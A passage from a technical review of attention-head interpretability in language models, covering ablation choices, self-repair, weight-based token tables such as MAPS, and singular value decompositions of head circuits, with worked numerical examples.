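| Zero | 0 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| Mean | 4 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Resampled | 2 or 22 | 0.12 or almost 1 | 1.59 |
| Optimal | 2.66 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

None of these replacements carries any information about the current text, yet the head looks almost nine times as important with resampling as with the optimal value. The mean, 4, does poorly because the head never writes that value, and using it raises "dog" to 0.50 on texts where the model had given it a low probability.

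The last row uses the method that Li and Janson proposed in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. Deletion removes information that later layers need. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which makes the model treat the text as a different text or puts the model in a state that never arose in training. To minimize spoofing, they replace the output with the constant that least disturbs the model's predictions on average, which they find by gradient descent starting from the mean. No other replacement that ignores the input can do better on average, because a randomly drawn value has an expected loss equal to the average loss of the constants it might take, and that average can't be lower than the lowest of those losses.

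Li and Janson compared the methods on IOI prompts. For the median component among GPT-2 Small's heads and MLP layers, the optimal constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. They define any damage beyond that of the optimal constant as spoofing, so about two-thirds of the typical mean-ablation effect did not come from lost information. Some spoofing may remain even with the optimal constant, because any value can affect later layers as if it carried information.

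The ranking of components varied less across ablation methods than the sizes of their effects did. As a reference, Li and Janson replaced each component's output with its output on a prompt with the same wording but different names, which removes the relevant information and little else. The rank correlation with this reference was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean ablation and resampling, and 0.590 for zero ablation. These results come from a narrow task, and the constant that optimal ablation fits to IOI prompts wouldn't be optimal for a whole corpus.

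The choice of ablation can also change which positions stand out. In the example above, mean ablation does about twice as much damage on the rare text as on a common one (0.69 against 0.33). With the optimal constant, the ratio is nearly 60 to 1 (1.57 against 0.03), so the rare text would stand out much more clearly in a ranking.

The choice of ablation method mattered less in the two-layer model. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* tracked each head's ablation effect during training with zero, mean and resample ablation, and the curves mostly had similar shapes. Resample ablation distinguished the types of head most clearly, but the differences between methods were small enough that the researchers used mean ablation by default.

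Mean ablation also requires choosing which text to average over. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) uses two averages in models of 360 million to 3 billion parameters. For tasks taught by examples, it replaces a head's output with the head's average at the last token of the task prompts. For ordinary text, it averages over natural text and measures the loss at every position in 10,000 documents from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The study removes heads in sets and compares the damage with that from removing random sets, to control for the harm that removing any group of heads would cause.

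### Self-repair

Even a well-chosen replacement can understate a head's contribution, because later components may compensate for the change. McGrath and colleagues found this effect, called self-repair, when they removed whole layers. It occurred even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and would be an obvious explanation for self-repair.

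Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested individual heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens of the Pile for Pythia-1B. They resample-ablated each head and measured the change in the correct next token's logit. They then compared it with the change in the head's direct effect:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

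Suppose a head contributes 0.5 directly to the correct token's logit. Ablation removes this contribution, but the logit falls by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so ablation understates the head's direct contribution by 60%.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families, mostly for heads in later layers. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model predicted the correct token better after the ablation than before. For some heads with a substantial direct effect, such as head 20.14 of Pythia-410M, they saw no clear relation between the head's direct effect at a token and the change in that token's logit after the ablation. Ranking positions by ablation effect for such a head could pick out quite different positions from ranking them by direct effect, and would miss any position where the repair is complete.

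Some self-repair doesn't involve any later head or neuron. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a scale factor proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so the division enlarges everything that remains. If S is the original scale factor and S′ the factor after ablation, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

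Suppose the original logit is 15 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. A 2% change in scale is therefore enough to produce nearly all the repair in the previous example. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, on average, on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. They treat this as a rough guide because ratios of such noisy quantities are often extreme and they had to cap them between 0% and 100%.

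Neurons in later MLP layers also contribute to the repair. Some partly cancel the head's output, so removing the head also removes the cancellation. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. A few neurons often accounted for much of the repair at a given token, but they differed between texts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

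### The 39% due to copy suppression

Copy-suppressing heads produce the same effect. In IOI, heads 10.7 and 11.10 have less to suppress once the name movers are gone.

McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the self-repair in IOI this accounts for. They ablated name movers and recorded each later component's direct contribution to the logit difference before (x) and after (y) the ablation. A component's share of the self-repair is its change, y − x, divided by the sum of the changes in all later components. Suppose a suppressing head's contribution goes from −1.5 to −0.5, a backup head's goes from 0.2 to 1.7, and no others change. The suppressing head accounts for 1.0 of the total change of 2.5, or 40%, even though it still lowers the logit difference.

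In GPT-2 Small, heads 10.7 and 11.10 together accounted for 39% of the net total. Components that change in the harmful direction reduce that total, so the shares of the helpful ones can add up to more than 100%. To check that the name movers were responsible for the suppression, McDougall and colleagues replaced the name movers' input to the two heads with activations from prompts using unrelated names. The heads then gave "Mary" and the first "John" almost equal attention.

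The other 61% comes from the remaining components, including the backup heads. Backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it, so they attend to it more after the ablation and raise its logit. McDougall and colleagues could not fully explain how the name movers' activity changes these heads' attention. When they removed the part of the signal along the unembedding vector of "Mary", the response of most backup heads hardly changed, so the relevant information must lie largely in other directions, which they did not identify.

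### A response that was already there

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair is a constant feature of the model and doesn't begin when a component fails. Using pairs of statements, one true and one false, they found one or two neurons in each of four models that carried about half of the signal for the answer. They then varied the strength of that signal. A strength of +1 is the normal value, −1 is the value from the opposite statement, and 0 is the midpoint between them.

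Zero ablation can fall far outside this range. If a neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one, the midpoint is 4 and one unit of strength is a change of 1 in activation. Setting the activation to zero on the true statement gives a strength of −4, while the false statement has a strength of −1. The ablation therefore makes the true statement look much more false than the false one instead of removing the signal.

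Between −1 and +1, the contributions of most of the later components studied changed roughly linearly with the signal's strength. This is evidence against a backup that stays inactive until the signal is nearly gone. In IOI, seven of the ten testable heads showed this linear pattern, and all seven contributed more to the right answer as the signal weakened.

Ahmad and colleagues interpret the slope as opposition already present in the normal model. But a backup head that contributes nothing at +1 and gradually more below it has the same slope as a head whose suppression gradually weakens. The result therefore supports a continuous response, but doesn't show whether a given head had been opposing the answer or was acting as a backup. Ahmad and colleagues also found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 30%, because they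 altered different components on a different task from Rushing and Nanda. Their method also needs pairs of texts with opposite answers, so it can't be run directly on an ordinary corpus.

### Reducing the error

Rushing and Nanda recommend either holding the scale factor at its original value or avoiding zero ablation, which changes the length of the residual stream most. They also suggest path patching, which limits the change to chosen routes through the model. Measuring only the direct path to the logits excludes repair by later components, but it also excludes everything the head does through them. This is reasonable for head 10.7, whose effect on loss is mostly direct, but it would miss the main function of a previous-token head, which supplies information to an induction head.

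Compensation can also occur inside a head when a researcher intervenes there. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) gives an example with attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is 1. If we remove the first position's score, softmax shifts its weight to the second position and the output is still 1. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the first position was irrelevant. The paper's method is meant to correct gradient-based importance estimates for this effect. Ablating the head's whole output avoids this particular problem because it replaces the output after softmax has been applied.

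*Structural Inference* (2025) leaves the head in place and scores it by its susceptibility, which measures how the head responds to a small change in the data distribution. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) describes the susceptibility for a single token as the head's response when one continuation of one context becomes slightly more common. Calculating this for many tokens gives a profile of the text each head is sensitive to. In a 3-million-parameter model, these profiles linked repeated sequences in the data to the heads that perform induction. Most of the evidence so far comes from very small models, and a susceptibility doesn't measure how much worse the model would predict without the head.

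## Reading a head from its weights, token by token

Corpus statistics and ablation can show only what a head does on the sampled text. A head's weights are the same for every text, so reading them could show how the head would treat any token, including one missing from the sample. McDougall and colleagues used tables of token scores, calculated from the weights, to check a hypothesis about head 10.7. Other researchers have turned such tables into a general method for finding out what heads do.

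### From matrices to a table of tokens

Elhelo and Geva write the table for a head's OV circuit as

M = E W_VO U

where E has a row for each token's embedding, U has a column for each token's unembedding, and W_VO = W_V W_O. (They treat vectors as rows, which reverses the order of the matrices in the earlier formulas.) The entry in row "France" and column "Paris" is the head's effect on the logit of "Paris" when it attends only to "France".

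In GPT-2 Small, M has 50,257² entries but a rank of at most 64, because W_V compresses a vector of 768 coordinates into 64 before W_O expands it again. Every row of M is therefore a weighted sum of the same 64 rows. W_V and W_O together have only 2 × 768 × 64 = 98,304 weights, too few to store a separate value for each pair of tokens. The head has to rely on regularities in how the model represents tokens, and a rule that suits some pairs will have side effects on others.

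*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) extended this approach from small attention-only models to all the weights of larger ones, mainly GPT-2 Medium. Multiplying a vector by the embedding matrix and then by an inverse of that matrix gives back the same vector, so any product inside the model can be rewritten as an operation on token scores. The QK circuit also becomes a table, with an attention score for each pair of tokens. In practice, Dar and colleagues replace the inverse with the transpose of the embedding matrix, because people read only the top few tokens of each row, and with the usual inverse those tokens represented the full vector poorly.

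### Four tokens and three heads

Suppose a model has two coordinates and four tokens. The first coordinate is 1 for French places and −1 for Egyptian ones, and the second is 1 for countries and −1 for cities. "France" is (1, 1), "Paris" is (1, −1), "Egypt" is (−1, 1) and "Cairo" is (−1, −1). The unembedding uses the same vectors.

Head A leaves vectors unchanged, head B reverses both signs, and head C reverses only the second. Each cell below lists the scores for "France", "Paris", "Egypt" and "Cairo", in that order.

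| Source token | Head A | Head B | Head C |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 2, 0, 0, −2 | −2, 0, 0, 2 | 0, 2, −2, 0 |
| Paris | 0, 2, −2, 0 | 0, −2, 2, 0 | 2, 0, 0, −2 |
| Egypt | 0, −2, 2, 0 | 0, 2, −2, 0 | −2, 0, 0, 2 |
| Cairo | −2, 0, 0, 2 | 2, 0, 0, −2 | 0, −2, 2, 0 |

Head A copies, since every token raises its own logit most, and Head B suppresses, since every token lowers its own logit most. Head C maps countries to their capitals, but it also maps "Paris" back to "France". Any matrix that sends "Egypt" to "Cairo" must also send "Paris" to "France", because the vector for "Paris" is the exact negative of the vector for "Egypt".

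Real heads have similar side effects, and these errors are visible in the weights. The OV circuit depends only on the source token, so a head that uses "keep" to help predict both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

### Scoring heads on known relations

Elhelo and Geva's method, MAPS (Mapping Attention head ParameterS), looks for meaningful groups of entries in M. The researcher lists pairs of tokens that share a relation, such as (France, Paris) and (Egypt, Cairo), and calculates

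relation score = share of pairs (s, t) for which t is among the top k tokens in row s

With k = 1, head C scores 1 on the country-to-capital relation, and heads A and B score 0. To test for suppression, MAPS first reverses the sign of the row, so head B scores 1 on suppressing its own source token.

For most relations, k is 10 in GPT-2, Pythia and Microsoft's Phi-2. It is 25 in Llama-3.1, whose vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens contains more variants of each word. Copying has stricter limits of 1 and 3. A head counts as implementing a relation if it scores at least 15%.

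To check this threshold, Elhelo and Geva generated random matrices with the same average and spread as the real OV matrices in each layer. In five of their six models, none of the random matrices reached 15% on any relation. In GPT-2 XL, five random matrices did, compared with 250 of the 1,200 real heads. A score of 15% is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but it is a low threshold for naming a head. Only 32 country–capital pairs have single-token names in Pythia's vocabulary, and five of them are enough for a head to qualify.

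The study covers 20 relations in four categories: algorithmic (a word to its first letter), factual (a country to its capital), linguistic (an adjective to its comparative) and translation. In GPT-2 XL, 38% of the labelled heads implement relations from more than one category, compared with 11% in Llama-3.1 70B. In the Llama models, heads that share key and value weights often implement the same or similar relations.

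### Checking the scores against the running model

Elhelo and Geva put each source word at the end of short prompts such as "This is a document about England". They applied the logit lens to every head's output at that word and recalculated the relation score from the tokens the output promoted. They tested each head both when forced to attend only to the source word and when allowed to attend to the whole prompt.

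With attention restricted, the two scores correlated across heads at 0.71 to 0.95 for 16 of the 19 relations tested in Llama-3.1 8B. The exceptions were a word to its last letter (0.67), a product to its company (0.46) and a worker to their workplace (0.44). The next table shows how some of the correlations changed when the heads could attend normally.

| Relation | Llama-3.1 8B | Pythia 6.9B | GPT-2 XL |
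|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.85 → 0.85 | 0.95 → 0.91 | 0.98 → 0.88 |
| Name copying | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.94 → 0.62 | 0.97 → 0.70 |
| Copying | 0.76 → 0.73 | 0.88 → 0.45 | 0.95 → 0.65 |
| Verb to past tense | 0.91 → 0.86 | 0.91 → 0.70 | 0.93 → 0.76 |
| Word to last letter | 0.67 → 0.36 | 0.44 → 0.43 | 0.61 → 0.20 |

The restricted test shows only that the OV table still works when the head receives a real vector from the middle of the model instead of a bare embedding. The drops in the table show how much of the agreement depended on specifying where the head attends. Elhelo and Geva point out that some of the low correlations concern relations that no head implements well. For example, the best head in Llama-3.1 8B scores only 0.10 on workers and workplaces. This can't fully explain the low correlations, because the best head for homophones scores 0.08 and the correlation there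 is 0.85.

They also tested whether the heads affect the model's answers. In Pythia 12B, they zeroed the outputs of the heads with the highest country-to-capital scores, at the last position of prompts like "The capital of France is". Accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.00. Removing the same number of other heads at random left it at 0.95, and accuracy on two control tasks stayed at about 0.90. This is strong evidence that the weight-based scores picked out relevant heads. However, only 31 of the 75 removed heads met the 15% threshold, so the test doesn't show that the labelled heads alone are responsible. Some removals were also less specific. Removing the heads for comparatives lowered accuracy on that task from 0.91 to 0.20, but also lowered accuracy on the control tasks from 0.92 to 0.63.

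The effects were often smaller in Llama-3.1. In the 70B model, removing 118 heads reduced accuracy on capitals from 0.84 to 0.29, but removing 133 heads for official languages only reduced it from 0.96 to 0.90. Removing 154 heads for pronouns had no effect. Other heads may have compensated, or the MLP layers may perform most of the computation.

### Describing a head without a list of relations

A head may do something that nobody thought to put on the list. The obvious way to find out is to read the largest entries in M, but these often belong to tokens with long embeddings, or come from just a few rows. Elhelo and Geva first choose the tokens on which the head acts most strongly for their size:

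salience of token t = length of (e_t W_VO) ÷ length of e_t

Suppose a head turns one token's embedding of length 4 into a vector of length 2, and another's embedding of length 1 into a vector of length 1.5. The first token produces the longer output, but its salience is only 0.5 (2/4), compared with 1.5 (1.5/1) for the second. In GPT-2 XL, a head's largest entries were rarely its salient ones, with an average overlap of only 0.01 on a scale where 1 means the two sets are identical.

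MAPS takes the 30 most salient tokens, lists the top five tokens in each of their rows, and asks GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to describe any pattern. GPT-4o found a pattern for 62% of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. The rate was 60% to 96% in the middle and upper layers, and 20% to 60% in the early and last layers. One head in Pythia maps "weeks" to "month", "months" to "year" and "years" to "decade". Another maps medical terms to parts of the body, such as "retinal" to "eye".

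Five graduate students checked 272 randomly chosen heads, counting a pattern only if it was apparent in at least 20 of the 30 rows. GPT-4o correctly judged whether a pattern existed for 80% of the heads. In 87% of its mistakes, it described a pattern that the students couldn't see. About 17% of heads therefore had an unsupported description, which suggests that the share with a recognisable pattern is closer to 45% than 62%. When there was a pattern, GPT-4o usually found it and described it well.

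A larger problem is that the description depends on only the 30 tokens with the most extreme salience, or 0.06% of the vocabulary, even though M covers every token. The labels for BERT's neurons similarly depended on the ten strongest sentences. Elhelo and Geva used random matrices to check the known relations but report no similar check for the descriptions.

Their other statistics do use the whole vocabulary. One counts how many different tokens have the highest value in at least one row of M. The count is small for a head that maps words to their first letters and large for one that capitalises every word. It generally falls in later layers, though it rises slightly at the end. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) ranks the whole vocabulary by how much of each token's unembedding vector lies in the space that a head reads from or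 writes to. The ranking shows which tokens are most relevant to a head, but it doesn't pair inputs with outputs as M does.

### A head that avoids its own token

MAPS analyses only what heads write, but a token table can also show what a head attends to. For example, head 1.5 of GPT-2 Small (unrelated to the bracket head 1.5 in the two-layer model) attends from a word to others in the same category, such as from "red" to "green" and "blue", but not to "red" itself. If there is no related word, it attends to the first token.

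To find out which inputs the head uses, researchers wrote prompts of shuffled words from hand-picked categories and measured how much the head attended to related words. They then mean-ablated each earlier component in turn. The token embeddings, the first MLP layer, and the part of the residual stream that bypasses that layer all mattered. The position embeddings and the first attention layer had almost no effect. However, the test would miss some uses of position because it sums attention over all related words, ignoring how the head divides its attention among them.

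These results suggested that each token's embedding plus the first MLP layer's output would be enough to reproduce the head's behaviour:

attention scores = X W_QK Xᵀ, where X = W_E + MLP₀(W_E)

In the full table, the ten highest-scoring tokens for "red" are other colours in various spellings, and none is a form of "red". The researchers grouped the 3,000 main English tokens by their scores and got coherent categories. Within these categories, variants of the same word, such as "east", "East" and "Eastern", also did not score highly for each other.

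A head can match similar words but not identical ones. Suppose the first coordinate of a vector gives the category and the second distinguishes its members, so that "red" is (2, 1), "blue" is (2, −1) and "Monday" is (0, 1). If W_QK reverses the sign of the second coordinate, sharing a category still raises the score but having the same second coordinate lowers it, so "red" scores 4 − 1 = 3 with itself, 4 + 1 = 5 with "blue" and −1 with "Monday".

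The researchers found evidence of this mechanism in the real head. They split W_QK into a symmetric part, which gives the same score when two tokens swap places, and a remainder that can't affect a token's score with itself. The symmetric part alone reproduced the pattern. Of the 64 eigenvalues they calculated for it, 33 were negative, so similarity along those directions lowers the score. That count is weak evidence, since a random matrix would also have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive. When they set the negative eigenvalues to zero, tokens scored higher with themselves and the categories remained. But they made this change in the token table, not in the running model, and they didn't report how much of the head's attention on ordinary text follows the rules.

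Softmax normalises each row of an attention table separately, so a score of 5 in the row for "red" doesn't necessarily mean more attention than a score of 3 in the row for "Monday". The researcher also has to decide what the query represents, because a table built with the wrong vectors would hide the head's behaviour. Head 1.5's query represents the current token, but head 10.7's represents the token that the model is about to predict.

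### When the input is more than one token

Like the tables for head 10.7, these tables treat each position as a single token, although real positions contain more information than that. The restricted-attention test partly addresses this limitation, since it used vectors from the running model and the correlations were usually high. However, its prompts were very short and contained little information about the word being tested.

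Words that consist of several tokens have no row in M. To see whether the scores still apply to them, Elhelo and Geva tested 11 relations on multi-token source words in GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models. In 53 of 64 comparisons, the correlation was higher than for single tokens or at most 0.05 lower. In the rest, it was at most 0.13 lower. This is good evidence that a head treats the vector for a multi-token word much as it treats the vector for a single token, at least for relations that can be expressed as pairs. Elhelo and Geva acknowledge that idioms and positional behaviour can't be expressed that way.

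Elhelo and Geva also acknowledge that MAPS works less well in early layers. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey, names the logit lens's assumption of shared coordinates as the main limitation of all such projections. On the input side, Elhelo and Geva pass the embeddings through the first MLP layer before applying a later head's weights for every model except Llama-3.1 70B, which gave better results without this step. They had no explanation in the weights for this difference, so choosing the right input partly depends on trial and error.

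Other researchers apply a head's weights to vectors from real inputs. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) sums the OV matrices of several copying heads and multiplies an internal vector by the sum. The result reveals information about a word's written form if the heads copy exact tokens, and about its sense if they copy meanings. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) similarly transforms the vectors for parts of an image, then turns them into words with the logit lens. *Head Pursuit* (2025) searches for a small set of unembedding vectors that accounts for most of the variation in a head's actual outputs on a dataset. These methods handle mixtures better, but they depend on a sample of inputs, so they lose the coverage of methods that use only weights.

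### Position and normalisation

Dar and colleagues leave out normalisation, arguing that it changes a vector's length but not its direction. This is reasonable for the OV table, because rescaling a source vector multiplies its whole row by the same number and leaves the ranking unchanged. It is riskier for attention, which depends on the differences between sources' scores, because each source can have a different scale factor. Suppose two sources both score −40 without normalisation, and normalisation divides one score by 1 and the other by 8. The scores become −40 and −5, and the second source receives almost all the attention.

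Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, included both normalisation and position in an analysis of GPT-2 Small's first attention layer. The input there is a token embedding e plus a position embedding p, divided by a scale factor σ. The attention score from position i to position j is therefore

sᵢⱼ = (eᵢ + pᵢ) W_QK (eⱼ + pⱼ)ᵀ / (σᵢ σⱼ) + b (eⱼ + pⱼ)ᵀ / σⱼ

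where b comes from the bias that the model adds to every query. The bias on the keys drops out, because it adds the same amount to every source. Multiplying out the brackets gives six terms, of which some depend only on tokens, some only on positions and some on both.

The term that compares tokens shows that some heads join word fragments. When the current token is "iens", the two highest-scoring earlier tokens in head 0.7, out of the whole vocabulary, are " sap" and "Al", as in "sapiens" and "Aliens". The position terms favour nearby tokens. On OpenWebText, head 0.7's average attention closely matched the pattern predicted from the position terms, but head 0.1 mostly attended to the current token. The position terms alone don't predict head 0.1's attention correctly because its token term strongly favours identical tokens and varies over a much wider range than its position terms.

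Kamoda and colleagues also found a case where normalisation has an effect like that in the example above. The first position's embedding has an unusually large variance, so dividing by the scale factor moves a negative attention score much closer to zero. The first token then outscores others and can act as an attention sink, which an analysis that ignored normalisation would miss.

The method is exact only in the first layer, where nothing else has been added to the embeddings. It also requires learned position embeddings like GPT-2's. Many newer models, including Llama, use rotary embeddings, which rotate queries and keys according to their positions, leaving no separate position vector to split off.

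### What the weights permit and what the text elicits

Even a perfect OV table leaves out how much the head attends to each token. If the entry for "France" and "Paris" is 3 but the head usually gives "France" 2% of its attention, it adds only 0.06 to the logit of "Paris".

MAPS gives head 8.11 of GPT-2 Small a name-copying score of 0.88. When the prompt was "This is a document about" followed by a name, the head's output promoted the name only 23% of the time. With the same weights, it did so 92% of the time after examples of copying, such as "John->John; Donna->Donna;". Elhelo and Geva attribute the difference to how much attention the head gives the name, and suggest extending MAPS to the QK circuit to find prompts that bring out a given behaviour.

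Head 8.11 is one of 21 name-copying heads that MAPS found in GPT-2 Small besides the three name movers from the IOI study. Six of the 21 were already known as backups. When Elhelo and Geva forced the heads outside the IOI circuit to attend to a name, their outputs correlated with their MAPS scores at 0.94. Reading the weights thus revealed an ability that the narrow IOI task didn't bring out, but it doesn't show how often the heads use that ability on ordinary text.

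*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) shows the same gap for induction. Kundu gave Claude Opus 5.5 the middle layers of three small character-level models, without their embeddings, and asked which heads performed induction. Claude could calculate with the weights but not run the model. In all 15 runs, it named the head with the highest measured induction score, which shows that even a token table isn't always necessary. For two of the models, it also named heads that scored only 0.03 to 0.19 on repeated random text, compared with 0.52 and 0.57 for the best ones. Their weights looked suitable for induction, but these lower-scoring heads did little of it when the model ran.

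Claude was much worse at identifying the training text. It answered "English" every time, although one model was trained on Python code and another on Japanese in Latin letters. This may not be a general limit of weight analysis. In the study Kundu was replicating, GPT-6 Astra named the language correctly in all six attempts on similar models.

A table for one head may also describe only part of a computation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits an attention layer's weights into learned components without treating each head separately. Most query and key components had some weight in every head. The paper calls this weak evidence that the computations are spread across heads, because a component can have some weight in a head without doing anything important there.

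## Splitting a head's weights into simpler components

A token table describes a head one vocabulary entry at a time, so its accuracy is limited by how well single tokens approximate the vectors that reach the head. Researchers can instead split the weights into a short list of simple parts, without using the vocabulary, and then work out what each part responds to. The usual method is singular value decomposition, which needs no data. A newer method, parameter decomposition, learns the parts from both the weights and a corpus.

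### Pairs of matched directions

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of pieces, each consisting of two directions and a strength, called the singular value. For a head's two circuits, this gives

W_QK = Σₘ λₘ qₘ kₘᵀ

W_OV = Σₘ ωₘ oₘ vₘᵀ

Every direction has length one, and the directions within each set (q, k, o and v) are perpendicular to each other. A head in GPT-2 Small has at most 64 pieces in each circuit, so the list is far shorter than a token table.

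Before the division by √d, the attention score from position i to position j is

Σₘ λₘ (qₘ · xᵢ)(kₘ · xⱼ)

so a pair raises the score when the current position's vector points along qₘ and the source's vector points along kₘ. In the OV circuit, the head reads how far the source's vector extends along vₘ, multiplies the result by ωₘ, and writes that amount along oₘ. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) uses the same reading of singular vectors for CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

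Suppose W_QK has the rows (1.8, 0.8) and (2.4, −0.6). SVD splits it into a strong pair, with λ₁ = 3, q₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and k₁ = (1, 0), and a weaker one, with λ₂ = 1, q₂ = (0.8, −0.6) and k₂ = (0, 1). If the current position's vector is (1, 0.5), its dot product with q₁ is 1 and with q₂ is 0.5. The scores for three sources are then as follows:

| Source | First pair adds | Second pair adds | Score |
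|---|---|---|---|
| A: (2, 0) | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B: (0, 2) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C: (−1, 1) | −3 | 0.5 | −2.5 |

The head attends mostly to A because of the first pair. If λ₁ were zero, the scores would be 0, 1 and 0.5, and B would receive the most attention.

A pair also raises the score when both dot products are negative. If the current position's vector were (−1, −0.5), the first pair would add 3 to the score of source C. One pair can therefore encode two unrelated rules, one for when both dot products are positive and one for when both are negative.

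### Why singular vectors might match features

SVD always produces a set of directions, whether or not they correspond to anything the model represents. In the head worked by hand at the start, both singular values of W_QK are 1, so infinitely many sets of directions fit equally well. Singular vectors are also perpendicular by construction, and there is no obvious reason for a model's features (the directions that represent properties of the text) to be perpendicular.

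Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, tested when a head's singular vectors coincide with features, using a toy model whose features they could observe. The model represents 20 features as directions in a 10-dimensional space. A token's vector is the sum of the directions for the features present, each multiplied by that feature's strength. The model learns to recover those strengths from the vector, and an attention head learns to attend when one chosen feature is present in the query token and another in the key token.

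After training, W_QK had a single large singular value. The corresponding q direction aligned with the first chosen feature, and the k direction aligned with the second. In a larger version with 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs of interest, every pair aligned with its own singular vectors, and pairs with stronger target attention had larger singular values.

This is roughly because W_QK has to give the chosen pair a high score and all other pairs a low one. Multiplying the key feature by W_QK must therefore produce a vector that points only towards the query feature, and multiplying the query feature by the transpose of W_QK must produce one that points only towards the key feature. Two directions that a matrix and its transpose map onto each other are singular vectors of that matrix.

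The features changed too. Without the head, they formed ten opposite pairs, spread evenly over the space. With the head, the features it used became perpendicular to all the others. Franco and colleagues attribute this to the reconstruction task, which penalises features that interfere with each other. The perpendicular arrangement explains how several features can match singular vectors at once.

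They also prove a result for a single pair. Suppose that each feature is present independently with the same probability, and that the head should attend when feature x is in the query and feature y is in the key. Let Σ_X be the sum of f fᵀ over all query features f, and let Σ_Y be the same sum over key features. The trained W_QK then has only one piece, with

q proportional to Σ_X⁻¹ x and k proportional to Σ_Y⁻¹ y

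If the features are spread evenly in all directions, Σ_X is a multiple of the identity matrix and q points exactly along x.

A matrix usually can't compute the yes-or-no rule when there are more features than dimensions, so the proof uses the rule's least-squares approximation, a matrix that already has the form above. It shows that this matrix is the only optimum for a head trained to imitate the resulting attention, and it assumes that training finds the optimum.

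### Correlated features and crowded heads

Features in real models overlap. Suppose the only query features are x = (1, 0) and z = (0.6, 0.8). The formula then gives q = (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to z and has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with x. This q detects x better than x itself does, because the presence of z doesn't affect it, but it isn't the direction in which the model represents x. Multiplying q by Σ_X recovers that direction, though an analyst would have to estimate Σ_X first.

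A second theorem bounds the error when the features are nearly even. The bound depends on a measure of unevenness that is zero for perfectly even features, and it stops being informative once that measure passes about 0.11 for both queries and keys. Franco and colleagues estimated the measure for GPT-2 Small, using the directions of a sparse autoencoder in place of the unknown features. They found values between 10 and 55, so the theorem gives no useful bound for that model.

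Their evidence for that range comes from an experiment in which they froze the toy model's features, stretched them along one random direction to reach similar values, and trained only the head. The average cosine similarity between a feature and its nearest singular vector stayed above 0.75. That is a weaker match than it sounds, because a random direction in ten dimensions has an average similarity of about 0.61 with the nearest of ten perpendicular vectors. Correcting with Σ_X improved the match considerably.

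A head may also need more directions than it has. When Franco and colleagues gave a five-dimensional head up to ten pairs to detect, the pairs with the strongest target attention kept their own singular vectors, while the weakest all shared the last singular vector. The head could no longer distinguish these weak pairs and could match a query feature from one with a key feature from another. This suggests that in a real head with many functions, SVD would be most likely to merge the minor ones, which case studies also tend to miss.

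### A test in GPT-2 and Pythia

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Franco and colleagues tested indirectly whether singular vectors match them. If they do, and only a few relevant features are present, then a few pairs of singular vectors should account for most of the attention score. The researchers call this sparse attention decomposition.

Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the method decomposes the attended token's score minus the average score of the other tokens. In the example above, this difference is 6 − (1 − 2.5)/2 = 6.75 for source A. The first pair contributes 7.5 and the second −0.75, so the first alone is enough to reach the total.

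They applied this to Pythia-160M on an IOI prompt, at heads and token pairs that earlier research had linked to the task. The decomposition became sparser as training progressed, and one to four pairs of singular vectors were typically enough to reach the total. The trend disappeared when they randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, which shows that the sparsity depends on the particular directions and doesn't come from a few large singular values. In GPT-2 Small, a few pairs were also enough in most cases over 128 IOI prompts.

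The count can make a decomposition look simpler than it is, because it stops as soon as the chosen terms reach the total. If the terms are 5, 4, −3 and −3, the total is 3, so the count is one, although all four terms matter. The test also covers only heads and positions chosen because they matter for IOI. It supports the claim that these heads use a few directions at a time on that task, but not that they do so on ordinary text.

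In some Pythia heads, the largest contributions came from pairs with the smallest singular values, because a pair's contribution also depends on how far the stream vectors extend along its two directions. A head therefore doesn't necessarily rely on the pairs with the largest singular values.

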